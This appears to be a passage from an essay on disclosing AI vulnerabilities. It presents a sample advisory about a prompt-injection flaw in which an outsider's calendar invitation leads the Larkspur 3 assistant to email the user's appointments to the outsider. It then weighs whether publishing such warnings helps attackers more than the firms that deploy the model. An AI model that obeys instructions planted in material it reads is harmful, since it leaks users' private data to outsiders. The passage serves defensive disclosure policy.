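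| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Published | January 3, 2027; next update January 17 |
| Affected versions | Larkspur 3 versions dated September 14 and November 2, 2026; the alias "larkspur-3" from September 14 to December 15 |
| Conditions | The assistant reads material from outsiders and can send email without the user's approval |
| Effect | An outsider can make the assistant send them the user's appointments |
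| Frequency | 46 of 200 attempts on the September version |
| Known attacks | None |
| Interim measures | Require approval for every outgoing email, or remove email access; check mail sent since September 14 |
| Fix status | Partial. The version of December 15 resisted 1,000 attempts with the reported method and variants. Other methods may work |
| Cloud hosts | The new version is available from the developer now and from its cloud partner on January 10 |
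| Withheld | The text of the invitation |

The conditions let most deployers decide within minutes whether the advisory applies to them. A firm that never pinned a version can use the alias dates to work out when it was exposed. "Partial" is more accurate than "fixed" because even 1,000 failed attempts in a row do not rule out an occasional success, and attackers can write new invitations.

### Whether a warning helps attackers more than users

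This advisory leaves out the invitation's text, but attackers can still learn from it which product to try and what to aim for. The clinic's receptionist can do little with the advisory because she can't choose the model, add a filter or see which version is running.

The application maker can do much more, and it can take the interim measures without waiting for a new model. Requiring approval before the assistant sends email may take an afternoon. Switching models is often slower. In Kim's sample, the median replacement needed six new lines of code in simple applications but nearly 700 in those that used a fine-tuned model. Only 8% of replacements switched to another company's model. A firm that has already tested a second model can use it if the first becomes unavailable. Fable 5 became unavailable in June, which frustrated customers quoted by Bloomberg Government (2026).

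The case for publishing is strong for Larkspur. Attackers already know that prompt injection works on many assistants, so they would learn little from the advisory, and deployers can block the worst effect themselves. The case was weaker for EchoLeak because customers could not block it themselves. If a jailbreak produces weapons instructions, cutting the assistant's access to email would not help the potential victims, so a detailed warning to every customer would mostly spread knowledge of the flaw.

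Warning deployers privately before telling the public is a reasonable compromise only when there are few deployers. If a developer warns 1,000 customers and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the message, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 63%. The developer could instead tell customers early how to protect themselves and explain why later. A message in November advising every customer to require approval for outgoing email would have protected the clinic without revealing that the model could be attacked through calendar invitations.
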